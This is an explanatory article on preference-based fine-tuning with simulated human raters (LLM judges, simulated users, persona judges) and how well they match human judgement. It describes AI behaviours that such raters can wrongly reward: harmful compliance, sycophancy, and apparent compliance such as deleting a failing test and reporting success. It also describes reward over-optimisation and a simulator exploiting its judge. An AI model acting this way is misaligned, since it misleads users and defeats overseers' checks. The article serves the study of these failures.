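# Simulated human raters as reward signals in preference-based fine-tuning, and the compliance they reward that people would not endorse

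## How preference-based fine-tuning works and where simulated raters enter

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a language model using judgements about which of its answers are better. Before this stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, then learns from example dialogues to answer questions instead of continuing them. Developers then collect judgements of its answers and shift the model towards the preferred ones. When people supply the judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Increasingly, other language models supply them. A model whose judgements stand in for human ones during training is a *simulated rater*, and the model that learns from those judgements is the *policy*.

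Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the method to problems whose goal is hard to write down. Few people could specify what makes a reply to an anxious student tactful, but most can pick the more tactful of two replies. Training on example dialogues gives the model a particular answer to imitate token by token, whereas preference training works on whole responses and also supplies examples of what to avoid.

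### The training loop

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI paper, described the training loop that later work builds on. The policy writes four responses to the same piece of text, and a paid labeller picks the best. The researchers collected choices rather than scores because people had found it hard to score consistently on a fine scale. A second network, the *reward model*, learns from thousands of these choices to give any response a numerical score. The policy then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Most later work compares two responses at a time, and its basic unit of data is the *preference pair*, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one a rater preferred.

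To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means running this in reverse: the optimiser looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the pairs. The rater's reasons appear nowhere in that expression. If the preferred answers in the data tend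 to be more flattering as well as more accurate, flattery can earn points on its own.

The policy then trains on a second objective, expected reward minus a penalty for drifting:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model it started from, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much their probabilities over responses differ. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Ziegler and colleagues used this *KL penalty* mainly because the reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it was fitted to, and because a policy optimized for the score without the penalty can end up writing incoherent text.

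This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

with $Z(x)$ there only to make the probabilities add up to one. The ideal policy is the starting model with every response reweighted by its score. Suppose two responses were equally likely at the start and equally good, but the rater overrates one of them by a single point. With $\beta=0.5$ the overrated response ends up about seven times as likely as the other. With $\beta=0.1$ the factor is about 22,000. Real training runs only approximate this solution, but it makes the role of the penalty clear: a larger $\beta$ limits how much a mistaken score can do, and it limits what a correct score can do by exactly the same amount.

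### Fixed pairs and fresh responses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. The solution above ties each response's score to the ratio between its probability under the policy and under the starting model, so one can put that ratio into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the score and train the policy on preference pairs directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

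The loss falls as the policy favours the chosen response $y_c$ over the rejected $y_r$ more strongly than the starting model did. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so all the rating is done before training begins. Because the loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, the probability of both can fall, as long as the rejected one's falls faster. Lambert reports a conjecture that some of the freed probability goes to behaviour that appears nowhere in the pairs.

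Online reinforcement learning keeps the rater at work throughout. The policy writes fresh responses, something scores them, the parameters change, and the next batch comes from the changed policy. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm of this kind that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and each response's *advantage* is its score relative to the group:

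$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Four responses with scores 4, 6, 6 and 8 get advantages of roughly −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The update makes the last response more likely and the first less likely, and leaves the middle two roughly unchanged. A bad response can therefore be reinforced if the rater scores it higher than the others. If all four are bad and the rater mistakes one for adequate, the update makes that one more likely.

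Lambert reads the published comparisons as giving online methods a slight edge in quality, while DPO remains widely used because it is simple and takes less compute. Some hybrid methods train with DPO on pairs generated and labelled during training. The choice affects rater reliability mainly because a developer can inspect a fixed set of labels before training, whereas an online rater must score responses that did not exist when it was last checked, from a policy that keeps changing to raise its scores.

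### Three places for a simulated rater

A simulated rater can label the pairs used to train a reward model. This is what reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) usually means, and early examples include Anthropic's Constitutional AI and Stanford's AlpacaFarm. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical version from Google. It used an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to score or compare responses without taking part in the conversation. The researchers gave the judge instructions, a text and two candidate responses, then recorded the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as its next token. Because judges, especially small ones, tend to favour a response for its position, the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. This gives a graded label, such as 0.6 against 0.4, and the reward model learns from many thousands of these.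 The same labels can be used directly in DPO, and Lambert notes that most popular DPO datasets now consist of model verdicts.

A reward model built this way can become outdated, because it learned from the early policy's responses and must later score a different policy's. Ziegler and colleagues found this problem with human labels. When they kept retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during a summarisation task, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's output. Retraining made no such difference on simpler style-matching tasks.

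The judge can instead score responses directly during training. Lee and colleagues prompted a model to rate each response from 1 to 10, averaged the ten possible scores weighted by the probability the model gave each one, and rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1. This avoids a separate reward model, which can become outdated as training changes the responses. But the judge stays fixed, so the model being trained can exploit a quirk in the judge's scoring for the whole run.

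Unlike the raters in both of these arrangements, a *simulated user* takes part in the conversation, playing the person who makes requests and responds to the answers. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, gave such a model a goal that the assistant could not see, such as getting a text rewritten more concisely, and let the two exchange up to five turns each. Two LLM judges that were given the goal then scored the whole conversation from 0 to 10, and the average served as the GRPO reward. The simulated user doesn't assign the reward here, but it still determines which conversations the assistant is trained on, so an assistant trained only with patient, well-organised simulated users gets no practice with impatient or disorganised ones.

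Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, use one model both to simulate the user and to rate the assistant. Before each new message, the simulated user produces a hidden assessment of the assistant's last reply, with a first-person thought, a note on whether the assistant followed the instruction, and a rating from 1 to 5. The ratings serve as the reward. The motivation is that real users often rephrase a request and carry on without voicing their dissatisfaction, so the text of a conversation doesn't show everything that went wrong. The model learned to produce these assessments from real chat logs, but the users in the logs never wrote them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred them afterwards from the transcripts, so the simulator learned to imitate users partly from another model's interpretation of them.

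### Why developers use them

The most obvious reason to use simulated raters is cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs at least a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while one from a capable language model costs less than a cent. Online training needs so many labels that this difference is decisive. Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on two million sampled responses, and used about 60,000 human comparisons for the summarisation models. At a dollar each, human labels for all two million responses would cost $2 million per run, compared with less than $20,000 for model labels.

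People are also slow to label. When Ziegler and colleagues collected labels during training, the run had to pause whenever the labellers fell behind. Suh and colleagues point out that with simulated users, nobody has to talk to a half-trained model that might behave badly. Naous and colleagues had the simulated user do the rating too, and report assistants as good as those trained with a separate judge, for less than half the computation.

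When a program can check a response, such as a sum or a piece of code, developers can use the result as the reward. They can't do this for a task like proposing an intriguing museum exhibit. For such prompts, developers now often have a model write a *rubric*, a list of criteria specific to the prompt, and have an LLM judge mark responses against it. Some criteria are close to checkable, such as whether the proposal includes five artefacts, each from a different culture. Others, such as whether it conveys a sense of mystery, depend on the judge's subjective judgement.

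The drawbacks of simulated raters are harder to measure. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" while synthetic data is the reverse. When choosing among four options, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Such scattered disagreement tends to average out over many labels, but a consistent error doesn't, and a policy under training can learn to exploit it because it is consistent. A simulated judge is therefore not a safer source of reward just because its labels are more consistent than those of human raters.

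### Compliance, approval and endorsement

Three kinds of wrongly rewarded response matter most here, and all of them look like doing what was asked.

- *Harmful compliance* is carrying out a request that people would want refused. Example: a user wants a message that will frighten an elderly relative into sharing her bank password, and the assistant writes a good one.
- *Sycophancy* is telling users what they want to hear, at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Example: the assistant calls a business plan ready for the bank although the revenue figures don't add up.
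- *Apparent compliance* is a response that looks as if it met the request or the scoring criteria but did not. Example: asked to repair a program that fails a test, the assistant deletes the test and reports success.

A rater can err in the other direction too and reward refusals of reasonable requests, which people dislike.

Whether a reward was wrong depends on whose verdict counts and when they give it. *Approval* is the verdict a rater gives at the moment of rating, and *endorsement* is the verdict a person would give knowing the facts and the consequences. Training on a simulated rater optimises simulated approval. The developer hopes that this tracks human approval and that human approval tracks endorsement, but either assumption can fail. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its main title with Lambert's book, treats AI feedback as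 replacing a human's probability of preferring one response with a model's. It examines how well the two probabilities match and how the mismatch affects the trained policy. Even if they matched perfectly, human approval might not track endorsement.

Both gaps already appear in the 2019 experiments. In one test, Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, then used this "mock labeler" in place of people to train a policy to continue book excerpts in a positive tone. The policy learned to score very well on the classifier, but 77% of the time human labellers preferred continuations from a policy trained on just 5,000 human choices. Training for simulated approval failed to produce the continuations people preferred, even when the question was as simple as whether a passage sounds positive.

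In the summarisation task the raters were people from the start, and the problem arose at the second step. The policies became what the researchers call "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the article and skipping the irrelevant opening. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by humans, though not to the article's first three sentences pasted in unchanged. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and they suspected that some labellers used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. The labellers' approval was real, but it is much less clear that someone who wanted an article condensed would endorse such a summary after comparing it with the original. The researchers warn that testing a policy on the same pool of labellers who trained it can show that the policy fits their ratings, but not that the ratings capture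 what people care about.

Some simulated raters are designed to reflect a user's approval. Naous and colleagues restrict their simulated user's thoughts to things a real user could observe, such as formatting or a skipped part of the request, and exclude judgements that user wouldn't know enough to make. This restriction is sensible if the purpose is realism, but it also means that a confident false answer on a subject the user doesn't know can get full marks, as it might from the real person.

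With harmful compliance, the two verdicts may come from different people. The user who asked for the frightening message approves of it and might still approve knowing all the facts. The relative and most onlookers would want the assistant to refuse, but they take no part in a conversation between an assistant and a simulated user. Imitating users more faithfully would not add their judgments, just as a rater that perfectly reproduced the 2019 labellers' choices would still have rewarded the copied sentences.

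## Choosing whose judgement to simulate and building the rater

Anyone building a simulated rater first has to choose whose judgement it should predict, because people in different positions judge the same answer differently. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether they can stop taking a prescribed medicine now that they feel better. A doctor would mark down an answer that leaves out the risk of stopping suddenly. A crowdworker comparing two answers in under a minute may prefer the one that reads better, and the person who asked may want to hear yes. A company with written rules for its assistant might want every such answer to mention the prescriber.

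Developers often choose whose judgement to simulate through small practical steps. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, built simulated raters to imitate crowdworkers. To select the crowdworkers, five student authors labelled a shared set of response pairs, and 25 pairs on which most of them agreed became an entrance test. They kept the 16 of 34 candidates who agreed most with the students' labels, all above 70%. During the project they also dropped a worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, which is what guessing would produce. These are reasonable ways to remove careless workers, but they can also remove careful workers with unusual taste. The GPT-4 check also made the human judgements a little more like those of GPT-4, one of the models that would simulate them.

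The guideline for these workers listed helpfulness, natural language, accuracy and personal taste as things to consider, but did not mention requests that an assistant should refuse. The researchers paid $0.25 per comparison and expected each to take no more than a minute, so they collected quick approval. About 18% of the choices were only "slightly better", and the researchers counted these the same as clear preferences in training.

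### What a judge prompt leaves out

An LLM judge takes its guideline as a prompt. Here are two invented ones. A developer who mainly wants a useful assistant might write:

> Read the user's request and the two responses. Which response is more helpful? Answer 1 or 2.

A developer who has thought about refusals might write:

> Read the user's request and the two responses. If carrying out part of the request would probably help the user deceive, steal from or injure someone, prefer the response that declines that part. Otherwise prefer the response that does more of what the user asked, and treat an unnecessary refusal as a bad answer. Answer 1 or 2.

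Suppose the judge compares two responses to the earlier request for a message to frighten an elderly relative, one that writes the message and one that declines. Under the helpfulness prompt, a judge that puts 90% on the written message is correct, because the message does help the user more. In the Bradley–Terry model, 90% corresponds to a lead of about 2.2 points. With $\beta=0.5$, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of complying by $e^{4.4}$, or about 81. A model that refused this request 95% of the time before training would then comply about 81% of the time. If the refusal prompt lowers the judge's figure to 10%, the trained model would comply less than once in a thousand times. These percentages are made up, but any figure above 50% for the written message pushes the policy towards writing it.

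A real judge might prefer the refusal even under the helpfulness prompt, because its own safety training affects how it interprets "helpful". The developer is then relying on an unwritten tendency that could disappear if they switch models. Asking only which response is less harmful has the opposite problem of favouring refusals too much, since refusing is nearly always less harmful. Even the longer prompt leaves the judge to decide what "probably" means, which is one reason some developers use rule-based rewards, built from many narrower checks.

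### A judge with written principles

In Constitutional AI (2022), Anthropic simulated the judgement of whoever wrote the rules, at least for harm. The policy generated two responses to a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer. A second model received the conversation, a principle drawn at random from a short list, and the two responses as multiple-choice options. The probabilities it gave the two options became the label, and Anthropic trained a reward model on these labels together with human labels for helpfulness. The human labels discouraged the policy from refusing everything.

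A rater built from written principles needs very little from people beyond the principles themselves. Its weakness is that a model has to interpret those principles to produce labels. Two people who agree that an assistant shouldn't help with fraud can still disagree about a request for a "firm" letter to a debtor, but the model will apply one interpretation across thousands of labels.

Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a constitution, though it says the approach has changed a good deal. Claude now uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail Anthropic's intentions for the model's values and behaviour. It lists several Claude models among its contributors, so the "author of the rules" is partly a model too. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude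 AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the new version moves from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles, while keeping some hard constraints such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. Broad principles cover cases that specific rules miss, but they leave more to the judge's interpretation, so a developer can't predict from the text alone how it will label a borderline pair.

### A pool of simulated annotators

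AlpacaFarm had a different purpose, which was to let researchers compare training methods cheaply on simulated labels and then rerun the promising ones with people. This only works if training on simulated labels goes wrong in the same ways as training on human labels, so Dubois and colleagues ended up deliberately making their simulated labels worse.

AlpacaFarm first tested a single GPT-4 prompt with a guideline and some worked examples. GPT-4 matched the majority vote of three people on about 65% of test pairs, and another person matched it on 66%. But GPT-4 was far more consistent than the crowdworkers, who often disagreed with one another. AlpacaFarm therefore used 13 simulated annotators, five running on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Their prompts varied in format, examples and batch size, and two of the GPT-4 prompts asked for a preference for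 long or short answers. AlpacaFarm also flipped 25% of the training labels at random. A thousand of these labels cost $6, compared with $300 from crowdworkers.

If the pool prefers a response with probability $p$, the flips change this to

$$0.75\,p+0.25\,(1-p)=0.25+0.5\,p.$$

Random flips turn a 90% preference into a 70% one and shrink the lead that a reward model should learn from about 2.2 points to 0.85. Dubois and colleagues call this noise unbiased because it never changes the order of the two responses. Real disagreement is more structured, since a worker who likes frank answers and one who likes gentle answers will disagree about particular kinds of response, whereas random flips affect every kind equally.

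Dubois and colleagues measured variability by checking how often one annotation differed from the majority of three others. The figure was 35% for people, 10% for the single GPT-4 prompt, 26% for the pool and 43% for the pool with flips. They also compared the majority vote of four simulated annotators with that of four people, which removes much of the random variation. For the pool without flips, the two majorities still disagreed on 38% of pairs, which they describe as low. Two groups of four people would also disagree on some pairs, but the researchers set the human figure to zero by definition, so the 38% can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

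#### Whether the rankings carried over

For the main test, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta, on 10,000 example instructions. They then trained it further with several methods, once on simulated labels and once on human labels. Simulated raters judged the models trained on simulated labels, and people judged those trained on human labels. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each system won against Davinci003.

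| System | Simulated raters | People |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning against a reward model) | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best of 1,024 (sample many responses, keep the top-scoring one) | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration (fine-tune on the top-scoring samples) | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Example dialogues only, 52,000 | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Example dialogues only, 10,000 | 36.7 | 44.3 |
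| Fine-tuning on the preferred response in each pair | 36.6 | 37.9 |

Across all the systems tested, the rank correlation between simulated and human results was 0.98, where 1 means the same order. Without the outside models it was 0.94. That is a good result for a method-selection tool, but it is based on six systems, two of which never used preference labels. The settings transferred less well than the order. PPO needed a KL coefficient of 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones, because the reward models produced scores on different scales.

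#### Over-optimisation, with and without noise

With human labels, PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling improved up to a point and then over-optimised, meaning that the reward model's score kept rising while people chose the responses less often. Training on labels from the noisy pool reproduced this pattern. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate kept rising and best-of-1,024 did much better than PPO, contrary to the human result.

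In each of these experiments, the raters who supplied the labels also judged the final responses, so the results don't show that a consistent judge prevents over-optimisation. GPT-4's labels were so regular that a reward model could predict them well, and GPT-4 kept rating the policy's responses highly. We can't tell from the curve when people would have stopped rating them highly.

When the researchers tested the parts of the design separately, the random flips caused most of the effect. Without flips, the 13 annotators behaved like the single prompt, and results kept improving. The researchers chose 25% because it was the lowest rate they tried that produced over-optimisation. Their experiments therefore show that noisy labels are enough to cause over-optimisation in a reward model, but they are weaker evidence that noise is the main cause when the labels come from people.

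Dubois and colleagues then asked people to judge policies trained on simulated labels. The best PPO policy from the noisy pool won 43% of comparisons with Davinci003, about the same as the 44% for the model it started from, although PPO had appeared to add ten points in the simulator. A policy trained on the single GPT-4 prompt won 50%, and one trained on human labels won 55%. The noisy pool was the more realistic rater and was better for choosing a training method, but the single GPT-4 prompt was better for training a model to release.

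#### Tastes that people shared, and tastes they didn't

Crowdworkers chose the longer response 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%. For responses containing lists, the figures were 69% and 63%. The researchers rightly counted this similarity as a sign of fidelity, but it also means the simulation reproduced a preference people might not endorse. The average response grew from 278 characters before preference training to 863 after 80 steps of PPO on simulated labels.

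The extra length was not always useful. When asked who made Berlin, the model answered before preference training that the German people did. After PPO on simulated labels, it wrote a long history claiming that tribes arrived around 2300 BC and that the Romans conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium". The policy trained on human labels also gave a long answer, which called Bismarck the city's mayor. The crowdworkers' guideline included accuracy, but Dubois and colleagues could not tell whether preference training had improved it.

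Simulated annotators also tended to prefer whichever response came first, and responses from the model they ran on. The researchers randomised the order, which turns the position bias into added noise, and gave all the methods the same training data so that none would benefit from the preference for familiar output. Sharing training data couldn't help with GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which were used as raters and also evaluated. Simulated raters scored each of them about nine points higher than people did. Self-preference may explain part of that gap, though the experiment did not isolate it.

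None of this tested how the raters handle harmful requests. To check their evaluation against real use, the researchers picked 200 instructions that people had typed into a public demo, but they left out toxic and unsafe ones. A rater could therefore agree with people on all 200 and still reward the message to the elderly relative.

### Simulating a particular person

The simplest way to simulate one person rather than a pool of annotators is a *persona prompt*, a description such as "You are a 45-year-old nurse who values honesty", followed by the responses to judge. This needs no data from the person, but the description leaves out most of what decides a comparison, such as how much detail this nurse wants or whether jokes annoy her. The model fills the gaps with assumptions about people like her. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that persona descriptions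 can be too sparse to predict preferences on a given task. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of related work that models with distinct profiles can still converge on a narrow range of behaviour. A developer who writes a hundred personas could therefore get judgements close to those of a single rater.

He and colleagues instead gave the judge examples of how a person had judged. They recruited 32 trained annotators to compare responses from a public Anthropic dataset, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness, with "neutral" as a third option. Each annotator judged 100 pairs per task. The researchers set aside 40 as possible examples and tested the judge on the other 60. The judge was given up to eight examples and first predicted whether the annotator would have a preference, then, if so, which response they would choose.

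Some versions also included a log of what the annotator clicked and how long they looked. Others included the annotator's spoken explanation, recorded while they watched a replay of their own session. The explanations helped most. The best overall configuration used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and eight explained examples, and its accuracy rose from 48% to 58% on harmlessness and from 50% to 56% on helpfulness. Guessing would give 33%. The click logs often made the predictions worse, perhaps because a long look can mean interest, confusion or distraction. Explanations took roughly five times as long per item to collect.

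Across all configurations, using a different annotator's examples lowered accuracy by about three points on harmlessness and four on helpfulness, so an annotator's own examples did help the judge predict their preferences. However, the method did not reliably beat a rule that ignores the responses and always predicts the annotator's most common label. That rule would be useless as a reward because it can't tell a good response from a bad one, but the failure to beat it shows that the judge captured little of each person's taste. He and colleagues didn't ask annotators to repeat their judgements later, so the highest achievable accuracy is unknown.

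The judge did worst on annotators who often disagreed with the majority. When an annotator disagreed with the consensus label, the judge predicted their choice correctly only about 36% of the time. This matters if simulating individuals is meant to catch responses that most people accept but a few have good reason to object to.

### Building a simulated user

People usually build a simulated user by telling an assistant model to play the part. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found that the model keeps some of its assistant habits despite the instruction. In one test, the simulated user had asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, supplied one in about 61% of cases, which makes no sense for someone who had just asked the question. In another test, the assistant said it couldn't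 answer and proposed a different topic. GPT-4o accepted the change in about 29% of cases. The smaller GPT-4o mini kept to the user's part better on both tests, so a stronger assistant is not necessarily a better simulated user.

A simulated user that accepts a change of subject so easily might also accept a substitute for what it requested. Using its ratings as the reward would then encourage apparent compliance. The tests examined the simulated user's next message, not its ratings, so this concern still needs to be checked.

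The researchers instead trained a model on what real users write. They took 384,336 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted without giving away the details. They then fine-tuned small Llama models to write the user's side, given that summary and the conversation so far, and to signal when the user would leave. Fine-tuning worked better when it started from models that had never had assistant training.

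The larger of the resulting models, UserLM-8b, kept to the user's role in 94% of the multiple-choice tests and resisted the change of topic in 95%. GPT-4o scored 74.6% on maths and programming tasks when another GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when the user was UserLM-8b, which repeated itself, added demands and left out details. Part of that difference might come from the small model's incoherence, and its output did need some guardrails, but real users are often unclear too.

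The researchers' starting models probably had no safety training, and Naous and colleagues warn that their model may produce more toxic language than an ordinary assistant. This could help it generate realistic harmful requests, but would be a poor reason to let the same model decide whether the reply deserved a reward.

#### Training with a Turing test

Fine-tuning on recorded messages also penalises plausible replies that the person didn't happen to send. They might follow the same answer with a complaint, a new question or a joke, but the log contains only one of these, so training treats the other two as mistakes. Wang and colleagues instead rewarded a simulator for writing something the person could plausibly have written. Their reward comes from a version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's words from a human's.

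They gave an 8-billion-parameter model some of a person's earlier conversations and a persona that another model had inferred from them. After some fine-tuning on real replies, the model wrote four candidate replies at each point in a conversation. A much larger model compared each candidate with the real reply, in random order, and gave a score $s$ from 1 (the real reply is clearly the human one) to 7 (the candidate looks like the human one). The reward for GRPO was

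$$r=\frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}.$$

A score of 4, where the judge can't tell, earns 0.5. The reward is capped at about 0.67 for scores of 5, 6 and 7. In early experiments without this cap, the simulator learned to exploit the judge by seeming more human than the real person.

The researchers showed 360 recruits a person's history and two replies, and asked which reply the person had written. The recruits picked the trained simulator's reply 57% of the time on chat data and 50% on Reddit discussions, up from 49% and 41% before the Turing-test training, so the gain held up with human judges. The 57% is slightly odd, because a perfect imitation should be picked half the time. This may be because the simulator still exaggerates what people take as signs of a human writer, even with the cap.

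Wang and colleagues also tried using only the inferred persona, without the conversation history. An LLM judge still found the replies about as human, but they matched what the person had actually said less closely. A summary seems to preserve someone's manner better than their opinions. Opinions matter more if the simulated user will also act as a rater, but the simulator did not rate an assistant's answer in any of these tests.

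## Checking the rater against people before training

Before training on a simulated rater, a developer can give it and a group of people the same responses and compare their verdicts. The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the percentage of verdicts that match. Raw agreement can make a useless rater look good, because two raters who nearly always say yes will usually match whatever they are looking at. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

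$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters gave their yes and no answers at random, in the same overall proportions as before. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. If a judge chooses between two responses shown in random order, chance agreement is about 50%, so 70% raw agreement gives a kappa of about 0.4.

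Neither number gives the direction of the errors. In a hypothetical example, people review 1,000 responses and find 50 unacceptable, and a developer then tries three judges on the same responses.

| Judge | Bad responses accepted (of 50) | Good responses rejected (of 950) | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Errs both ways | 20 | 30 | 95% | 0.52 |
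| Errs only by rejecting | 0 | 50 | 95% | 0.64 |

All three judges match people 95% of the time. Kappa identifies the judge that accepts everything, but the values for the other two, 0.52 and 0.64, don't show how differently they behave. The *false acceptance rate*, the share of bad responses that a rater marks as good, is 40% for the judge that errs both ways and zero for the one that errs only by rejecting. Training on the judge that errs both ways would reward a good deal of bad behaviour, while training on the other might teach the policy to refuse ordinary requests. The developer therefore has to count false acceptances and false rejections separately.

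### How closely people agree with one another

A simulated rater can't agree with everyone when people disagree, so its rate of agreement with people should be compared with the rate at which people agree with each other. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six models' answers to 80 two-part questions. On the first part, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, and random choice would give 33%. AlpacaFarm's single GPT-4 prompt also agreed with people about as often as a human labeller did.

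GPT-4's 85% agreement with people doesn't show that it judged better than the graduate students. If each person picks the majority's choice 90% of the time, two people match on $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of pairs, while a judge that always picks the majority's choice matches a person on 90%. A rater that imitates the majority well should therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other, and a rater that only equals human–human agreement can still improve. The 85% also excludes many close calls, because Zheng and colleagues recorded a tie whenever GPT-4 changed its verdict after they swapped the order of the answers.

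Agreement also depends on which pairs of responses the developer picks. GPT-4 and people agreed about 70% of the time when the two models being compared were evenly matched, and nearly 100% of the time when one was much stronger. In preference training, both responses often come from the same policy, so I would expect agreement closer to 70%.

### How many comparisons a check needs

If a rater agrees with people on a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen pairs, the 95% margin of error is roughly

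$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 70% agreement, 400 pairs give a margin of about ±4.5 points, which is enough to tell a 70% judge from an 80% one. Now suppose that 3% of the prompts are requests an assistant should refuse. Only 12 of the 400 pairs involve them, and for those 12 the margin is about ±26 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 44% to 96%. (The formula is crude for such small samples, but better ones also give a very wide range.)

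The overall score helps very little with this gap, because getting all 12 pairs wrong instead of right would lower it by only three points, which is within the margin of error for the full set. A perfect score on the 12 would also be limited evidence that the judge is reliable on such pairs, since a judge that errs on 22% of them would still get 12 in a row right about one time in twenty.

Narrowing the margin to ±5 points takes about 320 pairs of the rare kind. A developer who drew prompts at random would need nearly 11,000 pairs to find that many, so in practice someone has to collect these requests on purpose. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their study largely neglects safety, and a developer can learn very little about harmful compliance from their 85% figure.

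### What changes with the prompt, the scale and the model

A check applies only to the judge tested, meaning that combination of model, prompt and rating scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) varied all three in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*. In one experiment, ten recent models marked 600 answers to very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, using the correct answers as a reference. Combining the models with three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort gave 60 judges.

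The judges' accuracy averaged 96.5% and never fell below 92.7%, but accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes, and this varied widely. Wrong answers that the judge accepted made up 81% of the errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest. For a judge of average accuracy, which makes about 21 errors in 600 answers, that means accepting about 17 wrong answers with the shortest prompt and about 11 with the longest. Changing the model had an even larger effect. On a set of 124 questions where nearly all the judges agreed, GPT-5.5's errors were all rejections of correct answers, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's were all acceptances of wrong ones.

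The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high. Where at least 90% of the 60 judges agreed, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth, so an error that nearly all the judges shared would have counted as correct. Having the right answer available also makes the task much easier than most judging. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 tests on maths questions, but in only 3 of 20 when its prompt included a reference solution GPT-4 had worked out beforehand.

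The second experiment used ratings, which matter for online training because they can serve directly as the reward. The ten models rated sentences for toxicity and for positive or negative sentiment, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared the results with average ratings from 10 to 15 people. Most judges came close to the human ratings, with an average deviation of 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7. On toxicity, though, changing the scale alone could shift a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. This happened mainly with a scale from −3 to 3, on which judges rated sentences as more toxic than people did, perhaps because they treated zero as "neutral" instead of the middle of the range. Longer prompts reduced the problem. Averaging three different models cut the deviation by more than a third.

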